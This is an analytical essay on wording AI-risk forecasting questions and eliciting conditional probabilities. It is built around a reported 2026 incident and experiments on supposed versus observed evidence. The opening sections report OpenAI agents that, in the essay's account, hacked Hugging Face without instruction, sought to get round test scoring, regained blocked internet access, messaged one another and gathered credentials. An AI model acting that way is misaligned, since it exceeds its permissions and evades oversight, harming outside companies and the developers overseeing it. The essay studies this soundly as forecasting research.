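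The event to compare with this is the "power-seeking behavior warning shot" (ZA50). It happens if, by 2050, AI developers try "to disable or destroy an AI system of their own creation" that cost at least $5 million to develop, after the system shows at least one of seven behaviours. These include taking large amounts of computing power, taking control of a bank account, interfering with weapons, evading developers' attempts to curtail its activities, and hacking. There is no known official ruling on whether the incident counts, so the reading below is only an exercise.

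| Clause | What happened | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | The break-in was in July 2026 | Yes |
| A system of the developer's own creation | OpenAI made both models involved | Yes |
| Cost at least $5 million | The main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved | Almost certainly |
| At least one listed behaviour, done autonomously | Agents hacked an outside company without instructions to do so | Yes |
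| The developer then tries to disable or destroy the system | OpenAI stopped test runs and quarantined the main model's weights, the files that store what it has learned | Disputable |

The cost clause excludes very little. The appendix itself cites an estimate of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, in 2017. The behaviour clause is also easy to satisfy, because it doesn't require the hacking to be unauthorised. A model that works without supervision on an ordinary cybersecurity test is arguably hacking autonomously. This doesn't matter in the Hugging Face case, because the agents went far beyond their task and regained internet access days after OpenAI had blocked their earlier route.

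Whether the event has already happened therefore depends on what "disable or destroy" and "an AI system" mean. If a running agent counts as a system, OpenAI disabled many of them when it began stopping the test runs on July 19. But then any developer who ends a test after an agent misbehaves has also caused the event. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, so the event may have happened many times before the incident.

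If the system is the trained model, the answer depends on what "quarantine" means. Locking the weights away so that nobody can run the model would disable it, even if OpenAI could later reverse the decision. If the company only restricted access to a few investigators, it would be harder to call the model disabled. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in such incidents, which would require keeping those models in working order. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether ZA50 has happened.

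The expert originally spoke of conflicts that *cause* developers to shut a system down, but the final text requires only that they try to do so *after* the behaviour. A company that retired a model because it was out of date would satisfy the clause if the model had once hacked something. The expert presumably also had in mind a decision to give up something valuable. OpenAI gave up much less by quarantining its main model, a research prototype it never intended to release, than it would have by withdrawing a product.

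People who read only the title of ZA50 might reject the incident for another reason. METR found that the agents first wanted to get round the test's scoring, and Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Yet OpenAI also describes agents that stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected access and credentials for the group, behaviour much closer to what AI safety researchers mean by power-seeking. The text of ZA50 lists behaviours instead of motives, which avoids this argument and makes the event easier to judge, but a forecaster who had the title in mind could have supposed something quite different.

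On average, the superforecasters in the 2023 survey would have multiplied their extinction estimates by 2.4 if ZA50 happened. Whether that answer now applies depends on what OpenAI did with some files, which has little to do with human extinction. The agents' conduct is much better evidence about that risk, but under the question's wording, a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents and a single clumsy attempt to guess a password count as the same event. It would be better to ask separately whether a credible report describes an unauthorised break-in of a specified seriousness by AI agents, and whether the developer withdraws the model because of it.

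Manifold and Metaculus each had a question titled *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*. Before the incident, the probability of the event was 66% on Manifold and 70% among 12 forecasters on Metaculus. If judges on the two sites interpreted "disable" differently, the same facts could make one forecast right and the other wrong.

### What "if" asks the forecaster to change

A forecaster can suppose even a perfectly worded event in at least three ways. She can treat it as evidence about the world, so that an accident makes her think AI is harder to control than she believed. She can treat it as a cause, imagining that something brings about the accident but that the world up to that moment is as she expects. Or she can imagine hearing the news and ask what she would then think.

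To see how far these readings can diverge, we can describe her beliefs in more detail, as 1,000 equally likely futures. AI is hard to control in 80 of them, and in the rest it is easy to control and never causes extinction. Accidents are much more common where AI is hard to control, but they also prompt regulation, which cuts the chance of extinction in those futures from 30% to 20%.

| Future | Number of futures | Extinctions |
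|---|---|---|
| AI hard to control, accident | 40 | 8 |
| AI hard to control, no accident | 40 | 12 |
| AI easy to control, accident | 60 | 0 |
| AI easy to control, no accident | 860 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 |

These futures reproduce her earlier answers. Extinction happens in 20 of the 1,000 futures (2%) and in 8 of the 100 with an accident (8%). Learning that the accident happened therefore quadruples her estimate.

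The accident's effect as a cause is the difference in risk between making it happen in all 1,000 futures and preventing it in all of them. If it happened in every future, AI would still be hard to control in only 80, but all 80 would get the regulation that follows an accident. Extinction would then follow in 20% of the 80, or 16 futures, a risk of 1.6%. If something prevented the accident in every future, 30% of the 80 would end in extinction, a risk of 2.4%. The accident therefore lowers the risk by a third, even though learning of it quadruples her estimate. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, her estimate on learning of the accident is P(U|c), or 8%, and the risk if the accident is made to happen is P(U|do(c)), or 1.6%.

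Suppose the authorities impose regulation but keep the AI's role secret after half of the accidents in futures where AI is hard to control. The public then learns of 20 accidents from those futures and all 60 from the futures where AI is easy to control. Four of these 80 futures end in extinction, so her estimate after hearing the news should be 5%, not 8%.

"All else unchanged" is ambiguous. It should mean that everything *before* the accident stays the same and the consequences follow naturally. But a forecaster might also hold the response to the accident constant, assuming that no new regulation follows. If she did that while treating the accident as a sign, 40 of the 100 accident futures would have AI that is hard to control, each with a 30% chance of extinction, and she would answer 12%. If a questionnaire doesn't mention the response to the accident, people who agree about everything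 could therefore answer 1.6%, 5%, 8% or 12%.

The Hugging Face incident allows the same range of interpretations. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" about what capable agents can do without proper safeguards. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* treats it as a failure of safeguards in a research setting rather than a sign that AI agents are about to take over. The incident may also reduce the danger. OpenAI delayed some training runs and tightened its security. The Indian Express reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, sees the incident as a possible catalyst for legislation, and he supports bills that would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. An observer could reasonably become more worried about AI agents but less worried that governments will ignore them.

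Designers should choose the reading that fits how the answers will be used. Someone picking warning signs to watch wants to know how people should react when the news arrives, while someone choosing between policies needs the causal reading. In the biorisk study, specialists gave lower estimates when they supposed that safeguards were in place. This supports the safeguards only if the specialists treated them as causes, because part of the drop could reflect other ways in which a world that adopts safeguards might be more careful.

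The existing answers don't show whether people treated the event as a cause or as a sign. McCaslin and colleagues say that they did not restrict the links between events to causal ones and did not ask interviewees about causation. One result suggests that some forecasters treated the event as a sign. Superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction fell by about a fifth on average when they supposed that no *aligned* artificial general intelligence, meaning one that reliably does what people want, would exist by 2070. The absence of safe systems seems unlikely to lower the risk directly, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took it as a sign that no artificial general intelligence of any kind would exist.

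### Signs and causes in conditional markets

This confusion is familiar from conditional betting markets, where traders bet on an outcome and the organisers cancel the bets if a stated condition isn't met. Traders therefore care only about the futures in which the condition is met, along with everything that tends to accompany it. The market price estimates P(U|c), which treats the event as evidence.

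The Manifold prices for ZA50 show how badly conditional probabilities can mislead when they are used as advice. The probability of near-extinction was 45% if developers shut down an AI system for seeking power and 13% if they did not. A developer who took these as the effects of a shutdown would leave dangerous systems running. A more sensible explanation for the gap is that developers only shut down such systems in futures where the systems exist. The prices also contradict one another. The overall risk has to lie between the two prices in each pair, so this pair puts it above 13%, but the pair for the growth of deep learning revenue was 13% and 5%, which puts it below 13%.

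This problem is one of the main objections to the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that governments choose policies by comparing conditional prices. Officials might adopt an emergency measure only after seeing private evidence of danger. Traders would then associate the measure with disaster even if it helped. Supporters reply that the distortion shrinks if traders know as much as the officials when the decision is made. Another remedy is to decide a small share of cases by lottery and pay out only on bets about those cases, because the result of a lottery reveals nothing about hidden dangers.

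Neither remedy is much use for AI catastrophe. Nobody will use a lottery to decide whether to cause a fatal accident, and an accident is usually informative because people didn't know about the weakness that led to it. A questionnaire has one advantage over a market because it can include a direct question about the causal probability. A forecaster could answer 1.6% to that question and 8% to the other, though nobody would ever observe the data needed to check the 1.6%.

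### Events that nobody could learn of

Some events could happen without anyone being able to find out. In an example credited to Richmond Thomason, a man thinks that if his business partner is cheating him, he will never know it. This is reasonable if the partner is clever. But if the man learns that his partner is cheating him, he does know it. Supposing that something is true can therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from supposing that one has learned it.

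An AI questionnaire could easily include an event such as "Before 2031, an AI system deceives its developers and nobody ever discovers it." This event might justify a high probability of extinction, but it would be useless as a warning sign because no forecaster could ever learn that it had happened and change her estimate.

The deception question in the 2023 survey requires a finding from an inquiry or an expert panel, or a public report from the AI company, so people would know when the event had happened. But forecasters would then be supposing a deception that someone caught, which is partly good news about oversight, so their answers can't be used to estimate the risk from deception that succeeds.

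Most real events fall between these extremes. OpenAI's agents first left messages for each other in May, and an internal team noticed some of this later that month. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ongoing test, but they decided not to stop it. The public heard about OpenAI's involvement on July 21. Subramanyam said he could not be sure the incident was unprecedented, because reporting is voluntary. Manifold's version of ZA50 partly deals with this by requiring that "credible sources report" the shutdown. The event, as defined, then happens when the news does, but a secretive company could prevent it by not disclosing the shutdown.

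### A wording that fixes the reading

For a study of warning signs, the accident question could be written like this:

> Suppose that, before 1 January 2031, an official inquiry in any country publishes a finding that an AI system caused at least 100 deaths in a single incident, through actions that no person ordered or intended. You learn of the finding on the day it is published and know nothing else about the incident. The death toll could be 100 or far higher, so weigh the possibilities by how likely you think they are. Let the news change your view of AI as much as you think it should, and assume that governments and companies respond as you would expect. What probability would you then give to AI causing human extinction before 2100?

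The inquiry gives the event a date and ensures that people can learn of it. An attached note would still have to define an AI system and an official inquiry. To ask for the effect of an accident instead, a designer could replace the second paragraph:

> Imagine that this incident happens purely by chance. Until the day it happens, AI systems, companies and governments are exactly as you now expect them to be. Afterwards, everyone responds as you would expect.

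However, people may not read all this carefully. CX30 runs to more than 300 words, and a forecaster who loses track of its five alternatives may answer a simpler question of her own. McCaslin and colleagues used mental effort as a criterion for choosing between wordings. They also suspect that complicated questions attract fewer forecasters on public platforms, though they had not tested this. A longer text could replace one ambiguity with another, because readers would skip different parts.

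None of the AI risk studies has measured this drawback. In the meantime, designers can explain once, at the start of the survey, how to suppose an event, and keep each later question to a sentence or two, with definitions attached. They can also ask forecasters whether two borderline cases would count as the event, such as an accident with 95 deaths and one in which a human operator ignored a warning. Wrong answers would show which parts of the wording forecasters had missed, and designers could correct those misunderstandings before collecting any forecasts.

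## Why supposed evidence moves people less than observed evidence

A forecaster who knows exactly which accident to imagine still has to work out what she would believe after it. Under Bayes' rule, if she later learns only that the accident has happened, her new probability of extinction should equal the P(U|c) she gave beforehand. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people behave this way by telling one group a fact and asking another group to suppose it. In most of these experiments, the people who only supposed the fact made worse use of it, and in one they barely used it.

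### Cards and swing states

In *Updating* (2012), Zhao, Crupi and colleagues report three experiments they ran with Princeton undergraduates. Each compared 20 "learners" with 20 "supposers", matched in pairs so that both members of a pair answered the same questions.

In the first experiment, participants watched a deck of 20 cards, seeing each card for about half a second. Each card had a dog or a duck on one half and a green or yellow square on the other. Participants then shuffled the deck and drew a card face down. Learners saw half of the card, such as a green square, and estimated the probability that the hidden half showed a dog. Supposers saw neither half and estimated the probability of a dog *supposing* that the square was green. Each participant did this with five decks. The second experiment repeated the first with decks in which colour and animal were more closely linked. In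 one, 9 of the 11 green cards showed dogs, so the right answer after a green square was 82%.

In the third experiment, participants estimated whether Bill Clinton had won or lost particular swing states in the 1992 US presidential election. Each learner watched the experimenter look up one state's result on a website and then judged a second state. If Clinton had won the first state, the question was whether he had also won the second, and if he had lost the first, whether he had also lost the second. Supposers judged the same pairs of states but supposed the first result instead of seeing it. A control group of 20 judged the second state with no evidence at all.

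| | Learners | Supposers | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First card experiment: average answer | 50% | 49% | |
| First card experiment: average error | 9 points | 16 points | |
| Second card experiment: average answer | 50% | 48% | |
| Second card experiment: average error | 13 points | 21 points | |
| Election experiment: average answer | 64% | 53% | 51% |
| Election experiment: average penalty for inaccuracy | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

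In both card experiments, supposers were less accurate than learners, and the learner did better in 16 of the 20 pairs. The two groups' average answers did not differ, but a difference was unlikely because the experimenter chose at random whether to ask about dogs or ducks. A group's answers would therefore average about 50% even if it ignored the evidence.

The distance of each answer from 50% is a better measure of how far people moved, and the two card experiments gave opposite results on it. Supposers gave more extreme answers than learners in the first (19 points from 50%, against 14) and less extreme answers in the second (18 against 23). Zhao and colleagues think this may be because learners followed the decks more closely, and the second set of decks warranted more extreme answers. The card experiments are therefore evidence that supposing makes people less accurate, but they don't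 show that it makes people move less.

In the election experiment, participants expected a win in one swing state to make a win in another more likely, so a higher average means a stronger response to the evidence. Learners' answers averaged 13 points higher than the control group's. Supposers' answers averaged only 2 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The penalty in the last row is the squared gap between the answer and what happened. Supposers got a penalty of 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%.

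Each group had only 20 people, so the true effect of supposing a result could be several points. The learners also had an advantage unrelated to the difference between learning and supposing. By the fifth question they had seen five real results, from which they could have inferred how Clinton did in swing states generally, while the supposers had seen none. Comparing only the first answers would remove this advantage, but the published figures average all five.

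### Bags of coloured balls

In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) avoided this problem by using independent random draws. They recruited 450 people in the UK for an online experiment. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked one of two bags with equal probability and drew a ball from it. Participants knew how many blue and orange balls each bag contained and estimated the probability that the ball came from a particular bag.

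There were three groups of 150. The first saw the ball before answering. The second answered before seeing it, supposing it was one particular colour. The third also answered before seeing it, but gave an answer for each colour on the same screen. The economists use *hypothetical thinking* to mean judging from evidence one has not yet seen, and *contrast reasoning* to mean comparing one's answers for the different possible results. The second group had to do only hypothetical thinking, while the third could do both.

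| What participants judged | Average error | Underinference coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| The colour they saw | 7.2 points | 0.76 |
| One supposed colour | 11.2 points | 0.63 |
| Both supposed colours | 9.6 points | 0.70 |

The error is the distance from the answer that Bayes' rule gives. The underinference coefficient, α, shows how much of the evidence's strength people used. The strength is the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times likelier the ball's colour is if it came from one bag than if it came from the other. Since both bags were equally likely at the start,

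odds of the bag, according to the participant = (likelihood ratio)^α

A perfect reasoner has an α of 1, and someone who ignores the ball has an α of 0. Suppose one bag is 85% blue and the other is 15% blue. A blue ball is 5.7 times as likely to come from the first bag as from the second, so the right probability for the first bag is 85%. Someone with an α of 0.76 would say 79%, and someone with an α of 0.63 would say 75%. People gave the ball too little weight even when they had seen it, and less still when they only supposed it had been drawn. The drop from 0.76 to 0.63 is statistically significant (p = 0.021), but the drop from 0.76 to 0.70 is not.

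Supposing also made people less consistent. Some rounds repeated an earlier pair of bags with the labels swapped, and people who supposed one colour gave less similar answers the second time than people who saw the ball. If drawing one colour raises the probability, drawing the other must lower it. Yet among the cases where the researchers could compare a person's answers for the two colours, both answers moved in the same direction 14% of the time for people who supposed the colour and 6% for people who saw the ball. Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the reason, since people who supposed one colour spent about as long on each question as those who saw the ball, and they found the task harder. Practice didn't help either, as their error grew by about 0.4 points per round.

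### When considering both results helps

Judging both colours together helped only when they were equally informative, as with the 85% and 15% bags. For such pairs, supposing one colour added 4.5 points of error, while supposing both added 1 point, which could be chance. In other pairs, one colour was much stronger evidence than the other. If one bag is 95% blue and the other is 30% blue, a blue ball is 3.2 times more likely to come from the first bag, but an orange ball is 14 times more likely to come from the second. For these pairs, supposing one colour added 3.6 points of error and supposing both added 3.3.

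Aina and colleagues trace this to people who treated lopsided bags as if they were symmetric. With symmetric bags, the right answers for the two colours are mirror images, so the second answer is a useful check on the first. People gave mirror-image answers in about 14% of the lopsided cases too. Their errors grew as the bags became more lopsided, while other participants' errors did not.

Supposing impaired people's updating more when the evidence was stronger. In lopsided pairs, all three groups also made less use of the colour that gave stronger evidence, which was always the rarer one. Both results matter for warning signs such as an AI accident that kills 100 people, which would also be rare and strong evidence. However, neither way of supposing made a statistically significant difference for one symmetric pair, with bags that were 70% and 30% blue.

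Before running the experiment, the researchers asked 38 academic experts in economics whether people who supposed each colour of ball would answer more or less accurately than people who saw the ball. Fourteen expected supposing to give more accurate answers and 23 expected no difference. Only one correctly expected less accurate answers. Questionnaire designers therefore have little reason to trust their own intuition about how well people suppose things. The study may change, since Aina's CV, which includes talks scheduled for 2026, still lists it as a working paper.

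### The cost to the accident question

The accident question is lopsided too, because an accident is stronger evidence for extinction than the absence of one is against it. In the forecaster's original table, an accident happens in 40% of the futures that end in extinction and in 9.4% of those that don't, so its likelihood ratio is about 4.3. There is no accident in 60% of the futures that end in extinction and in 90.6% of the others, which gives a ratio of about 1.5 in the opposite direction.

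As an illustration, suppose she uses evidence as the participants in the bag experiment did. She starts with odds of 2 to 98. If she made full use of the accident as evidence, she would multiply those odds by 4.3 and reach 8%. If she observes the accident, with an α of 0.76, she multiplies them by only 3.0 and reaches 5.8%. If she only supposes it, with an α of 0.63, she multiplies them by 2.5 and answers 4.8%. The table shows how each answer changes the measures used to choose warning signs, if she still gives extinction 2% and the accident 10%. The last row shows the result if she discounts the accident even more.

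| Probability of extinction after the accident | Relative risk | Share of the maximum value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (full use of the evidence) | 4 | 6.6% |
| 5.8% (observing) | 2.9 | 2.9% |
| 4.8% (supposing) | 2.4 | 1.8% |
| 4% (a larger discount) | 2 | 0.9% |

Forecasters' probability of catastrophe is only one percentage point lower when they suppose the event than when they observe it, but that difference lowers the event's score by two fifths and could lead a researcher to drop a good warning sign from the list.

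This matters more because events can lose different shares of their scores, which can change their ranking. A second event might have a probability of 1% and raise the forecaster's estimate to 33%. If she uses the evidence fully, this event scores 7.1%, slightly more than the accident's 6.6%. If she only supposes both events, with an α of 0.63, her answer for the second one falls to 13% and its score to 1.5%. The accident then scores 1.8%, so the order reverses even though α is the same for both. If people discount strong evidence more heavily, as in the bag experiment, rare and alarming events would fall even further behind.

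Discounting can also make her current estimate inconsistent with her future ones. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% today and the chance of the accident at 10%. When asked to suppose the accident, she answers 4%, which implies 1.78% if there is no accident. If a real accident would take her to 8%, the average of her future estimates is 10% × 8% + 90% × 1.78% = 2.4%. She can therefore expect her estimate to rise on average, which a coherent forecaster should not. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) asks how worried people will be once they can see advanced AI up close, and argues that they should worry accordingly now. For people who think a catastrophe unlikely, he treats consistently growing worry as a red flag, though he thinks some reasonable views do predict it. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the forecaster is too calm today or would overreact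 to the accident.

### Possible explanations

Zhao and colleagues suggest that people who only suppose the evidence may be unable to imagine what it would be like to really believe it. Their example is lions roaming the reader's neighbourhood. Few people could say in advance what else they would believe if that happened. This is a plausible account of how people think about an AI disaster, but it explains the bag experiment less well, because anyone can imagine a blue ball.

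Aina and colleagues say that people perceive hypothetical signals as less informative. This describes the lower coefficient but doesn't explain why people would treat a ball as weaker evidence when they haven't seen it yet.

*Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking* (Ellis and Spiegler, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation. It models a person's knowledge as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The person reasons by following links one step at a time, but can take only a limited number of steps, and may take fewer from a supposed fact than from an observed one. The main example is a bidder in an auction for an object whose value depends partly on information that only the rival has. Winning would be a sign that this information was discouraging. But winning is still hypothetical when the bidder chooses a bid, so the bidder doesn't make that inference and pays too much.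 Experiments have found that people bid more sensibly in open auctions, where they can see what their rivals do.

The same failure could occur with the accident question. AI is hard to control in 8% of the forecaster's 1,000 equally likely futures, and this makes both accidents and extinction more likely. Learning of an accident should therefore raise her probability that AI is hard to control from 8% to 40%. The risk of extinction is 20% in futures where AI is hard to control and an accident has happened, so she should answer 40% × 20% = 8%. If she doesn't reason back from the accident to its cause, she leaves the probability that AI is hard to control at 8% and remembers only that accidents lead to regulation. She then answers 8% × 20% = 1.6%, which is less than her unconditional 2%. Ellis and Spiegler note that people may find it harder to reason from effects to causes than from causes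 to effects. A forecaster who says an accident would lower the risk may therefore have chosen the causal reading, or she may have missed a step. This remains a hypothesis about forecasters, because the theory organises earlier experiments and offers no new data.

Emotion could also make people respond differently to supposed evidence than to evidence they observe. Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, gave people an IQ test and then showed each of them a number from 1 to 10. A computer had drawn the number from one of two boxes, with an even chance of each. In the first box, every ball showed the person's true rank, with 1 as the best. The second had one ball for each number. Participants estimated the probability that their number came from the first box, while a control group considered each of the ten numbers hypothetically. People who received a 1, 2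 or 3 gave answers about 10 points higher than people who received worse numbers, but the control group showed no such preference for good news. Otherwise, both groups gave the evidence about the same weight.

This partly conflicts with the other experiments, because it suggests that people can use a supposed fact as well as a real one when they have no stake in it. But the control group considered all ten numbers, and comparing possible results sometimes helped in the bag experiment too. Forecasters may well have feelings about AI accidents. One who has spent years warning about AI might see an accident as vindication, while one who works at an AI company might look for reasons to dismiss it. Neither would feel much when only supposing an accident, so their answers could miss reactions in both directions.

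Real events also bring details that a questionnaire leaves out. These details can't explain the results with the balls, since a drawn ball reveals only its colour, and they needn't make real news more persuasive on average. The forecaster's 8% is a weighted average of her responses to a small accident, which would take her to 4%, and a rarer large one, which would take her to 44%. If an accident happens, it will probably be small, and she will give 4%. A researcher who saw this might conclude that she had overestimated her reaction, even though she had predicted it perfectly. To compare supposing with learning fairly, a study must give both groups exactly the same information.

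Forecasters may also anchor on the unconditional probability they have just written down, keeping their conditional answer closer to it. Zhao and colleagues did not ask participants who supposed the evidence for an unconditional probability, so this anchoring cannot explain the election result.

### Imagining too well

Asking forecasters to imagine the event more vividly could make up for weak imagination, but older research shows that imagining an outcome can itself raise the probability people give it. In a study published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. People rated a candidate's chances higher if they had imagined him winning. Derek Koehler's 1991 review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, found a similar effect when people explained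 why something might be true. Koehler argued that people explaining a claim temporarily treat it as true and interpret the evidence accordingly, and that some of the resulting confidence remains afterwards.

These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues because the studies measured different probabilities. Carroll measured how likely people thought the imagined event was, which corresponds to P(c), while Zhao and colleagues measured how likely people thought something else was if the event had happened, which corresponds to P(U|c). A forecaster could easily become too confident that the accident will happen and also fail to think through what it would mean.

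A vivid description could therefore correct one of the forecaster's answers but distort another. If imagining the accident raised her P(c) from 10% to 15% and left her other two answers unchanged, the event's score would rise from 6.6% to about 11%, even though her view of AI hadn't changed. If she also imagined the path from the accident to extinction, her P(U|c) could become too high for the reason Koehler describes. Designers who use vivid material can at least ask for P(c) before showing it.

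### Remedies

Designers could give forecasters a short news report from the supposed future, such as a page dated 2030 about the inquiry's findings. This might make the event feel more real and help them work through its consequences. Nobody appears to have tested whether it brings conditional risk forecasts closer to what people think after real news. Any report also has to include details that change the question. If it gives a death toll of 300, for example, the forecaster is judging the risk after a small accident rather than a large one with 3,000 deaths. Designers could write one report for each kind of accident and weight her answers by how likely she thinks each kind is, but that would take longer, and the vivid reports could still inflate her answers.

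Asking forecasters to suppose both the accident and its absence is the only one of these remedies that a controlled experiment has tested, and that experiment used coloured balls. The results aren't encouraging for the accident question, because an accident would be stronger evidence than its absence. A forecaster might wrongly assume that if an accident would multiply the odds of extinction by 4.3, its absence should divide them by 4.3. That would give an extinction risk of about 0.5% without an accident, when the forecaster's other answers imply 1.33%. A note explaining that a rare event's absence is usually weak evidence might prevent this mistake, but it would also need testing.

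Aina and colleagues suggest encouraging people to imagine each possibility carefully and compare their answers before moving on. They cite a study by Ashraf and colleagues in which people learned to imagine future scenarios better and had better economic outcomes, but leave open whether such training would improve probability judgments.

Ellis and Spiegler's theory suggests another remedy, asking about the missing steps. Before giving P(U|c), the forecaster could estimate the probability that AI is hard to control if the accident happens (40%), and then the probability of extinction if the accident happens and AI is hard to control (20%). Multiplying these gives a P(U|c) of 8%, because she thinks extinction cannot happen if AI is easy to control. This method also avoids vivid imagery. But it works only if the steps match how the forecaster thinks about the risk, and a designer who chooses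 them might impose a theory on people who don't share it.

Instead of changing the question, a researcher could correct the answers afterwards. In the bag experiment, the coefficient was about 1.2 times as large after observing evidence as after supposing it. Raising the accident's likelihood ratio to the power of 1.2 would turn a stated 8% into 10.5%. This adjustment could be a reasonable way to check how sensitive a ranking of warning signs is to discounting. But using it to correct any one person's forecast would be unjustified, because nobody has measured the coefficient for AI forecasters.

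### From students and balls to expert forecasters

The discount could be larger or smaller in AI risk surveys than in these experiments. In the bag experiment, participants started at 50% and knew the exact strength of the evidence. A forecaster who starts at 2% has to estimate that strength herself. She may also give the wrong weight to her starting point, an error that the coefficient does not include. Aina and colleagues left out weak evidence because other studies had found that people overreact to it. The accident's likelihood ratio of 4.3 is within the range they tested, but the ratio of 1.5 for its absence is weak, so forecasters might overreact to a few years without an accident.

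Superforecasters have far more practice with probabilities than most students and may be better at supposing. But an AI catastrophe is harder to imagine than a state election result. In the bag experiment, people who did well on a test of reflective thinking made smaller errors in every group, but there was no clear sign that supposing reduced their accuracy less than other people's.

The AI risk studies don't show whether their participants discounted supposed events. Seven of the eight superforecasters surveyed by McCaslin and colleagues gave an average relative risk of about 1 for "administrative disempowerment". They may have discounted the event because it was only supposed, as the supposers in the election experiment seemed to do when they gave almost the same answers as people with no evidence. But they may also have thought it through and found the event uninformative. Real evidence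 doesn't always move forecasters either. Nearly half of those who returned after the laboratory trial left their estimates of outbreak risk unchanged.

A version of the election experiment could settle this for AI forecasters. Organizations that evaluate AI models often know a result weeks before they publish it. If the forecasters agreed to keep the result confidential, an organization could tell it to a randomly chosen third of them, ask another third to suppose it, and ask the rest for their estimates without mentioning it. The first two groups would read the same description, so extra details could not explain a difference between their estimates.

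The panel would have to be much larger than those in the AI extinction studies. The gap between 5.8% and 4.8% is about 0.19 on the natural-log odds scale. Even if the researchers recorded each person's change from an earlier estimate, and those changes had a standard deviation of only 0.5, they would need about 110 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Using several unpublished results would reduce that number if each forecaster learned some of the results and only supposed the others.

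## Choosing which probabilities to ask for and checking that they fit together

AI risk surveys usually ask for P(U|c) directly. A designer could instead ask how many times the accident would multiply the risk, or how likely it is that the accident and extinction will both happen. The choice matters because a forecaster's answers to these questions are often inconsistent with one another, though a perfectly coherent forecaster could convert any of them into the others. Some formats make these mistakes much easier to find.

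### Six ways to ask about the accident

These are the main options for the forecaster who puts extinction at 2% and the accident at 10%.

| Format | Her answer | What she has to do | What an analyst can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(U\|c) alone | 8% | Suppose the accident and judge the risk | 10% × 8% is no more than 2% |
| P(U\|c) and P(U\|¬c) | 8% and 1.33% | Also suppose that no accident happens | The weighted average is 2% |
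| Four joint probabilities | 0.8%, 9.2%, 1.2% and 88.8% | Divide all futures into four groups | They add up to 100% and match her other answers |
| Multiplier on P(U) | 4 | Compare the risk after an accident with the risk today | It is no more than 10 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.3 | Compare how common accidents are in futures with and without extinction | It is no more than about 12 |
| Grid of scenarios | A probability and a risk for each combination of several events | Imagine every combination separately | The probabilities add up to 100%, and the average risk is 2% |

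Most of these checks compare her answer with P(U), P(c) or both, so a researcher who collects only P(U|c) can check almost nothing.

If the event is unlikely, asking for P(U|c) and calculating P(U|¬c) is much safer than the reverse. An error of one percentage point in her 8% would change the calculated P(U|¬c) by only 0.11 points. If the researcher instead asked for P(U|¬c) and she rounded 1.33% to 1%, the calculated risk after an accident would be 11%. If she rounded to 1.5%, it would be 6.5%.

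Asking for both conditional probabilities lets the analyst check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent, because any three of the four numbers determine the fourth. The check should allow for small discrepancies. For example, a P(U|¬c) of 1.5% implies a P(U) of 2.15%, and the difference from 2% could be due to rounding.

Asking for the second conditional probability can also improve the estimate of P(U). *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports that probabilities calculated from conditional ones were more reliable and accurate than direct estimates, apparently because the calculation reduces random errors and overly extreme answers. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a formula for the random error that remains. The benefit is small for the accident question, however. If both conditional answers have independent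 errors of the same size and P(c) is exact, their weighted average has 29% less error than either answer alone for an event with a 50% chance. The reduction is only 9% for an event with a 10% chance, because P(U|¬c) gets 90% of the weight.

### Dividing one answer by another

P(U|c) is defined as P(U and c) divided by P(c), so a researcher could ask for those two probabilities and divide. In *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009) tested whether the result matches the conditional probability people give when asked for it directly. Zhao also led the later experiments with cards and swing states.

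In each of the first two experiments, 45 Princeton undergraduates saw sets of 20 coloured shapes, in flashes too short for counting. The same sets came round several times, apparently without anyone noticing, each time with a different question. A student might estimate the probability that a random shape was red, that it was a red square, or that it was square *assuming* it was red. The second experiment added a question about shapes that had one feature but not the other, such as red shapes that weren't square. These are its average results:

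| True conditional probability | Direct answer | Joint probability ÷ single probability | Calculated from two joint probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 65% | 45% |
| 67% | 63% | 100% | 71% |
| 89% | 83% | 115% | 86% |

The direct answers were close to the truth. Simple division gave results that were far too high and sometimes impossible, mainly because people overestimated the combinations. When 10% of the shapes were red squares, for example, the average estimate was 17%. The last column divides the probability of a red square by the sum of the probabilities of a red square and a red shape that isn't square. This is more accurate than simple division because people overestimate both probabilities, so the errors partly cancel.

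The third experiment used future events, which are closer to AI forecasting. The researchers recruited 557 people online and gave them 12 pairs of events, such as a merger between NASA and the European Space Agency by 2030 and humans walking on Mars by 2050. Each person answered only one kind of question about each pair, so the ratios combine averages from different people. On average, people gave the merger a probability of 45%, a merger with a Mars landing 47%, and a merger without one 43%. The last two probabilities should add up to the first, 45%, but they add up to 90%.

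Across all 12 pairs, the direct conditional answers averaged 45%, simple division gave 91%, and the calculation from two joint probabilities gave 50%. Zhao and colleagues call the joint-probability calculation remarkably accurate in predicting the direct answers, but its errors on individual pairs were larger than the overall averages suggest. The gap between the calculated and direct answers for each pair averaged about 8 points, and for one pair people said 26% and the calculation gave 46%. The direct answers ranged from 19% to 74%, and the calculated ones only from 37% to 61%. A method that pulls answers towards the middle like this would be useless for a catastrophe with a probability of a few per cent.

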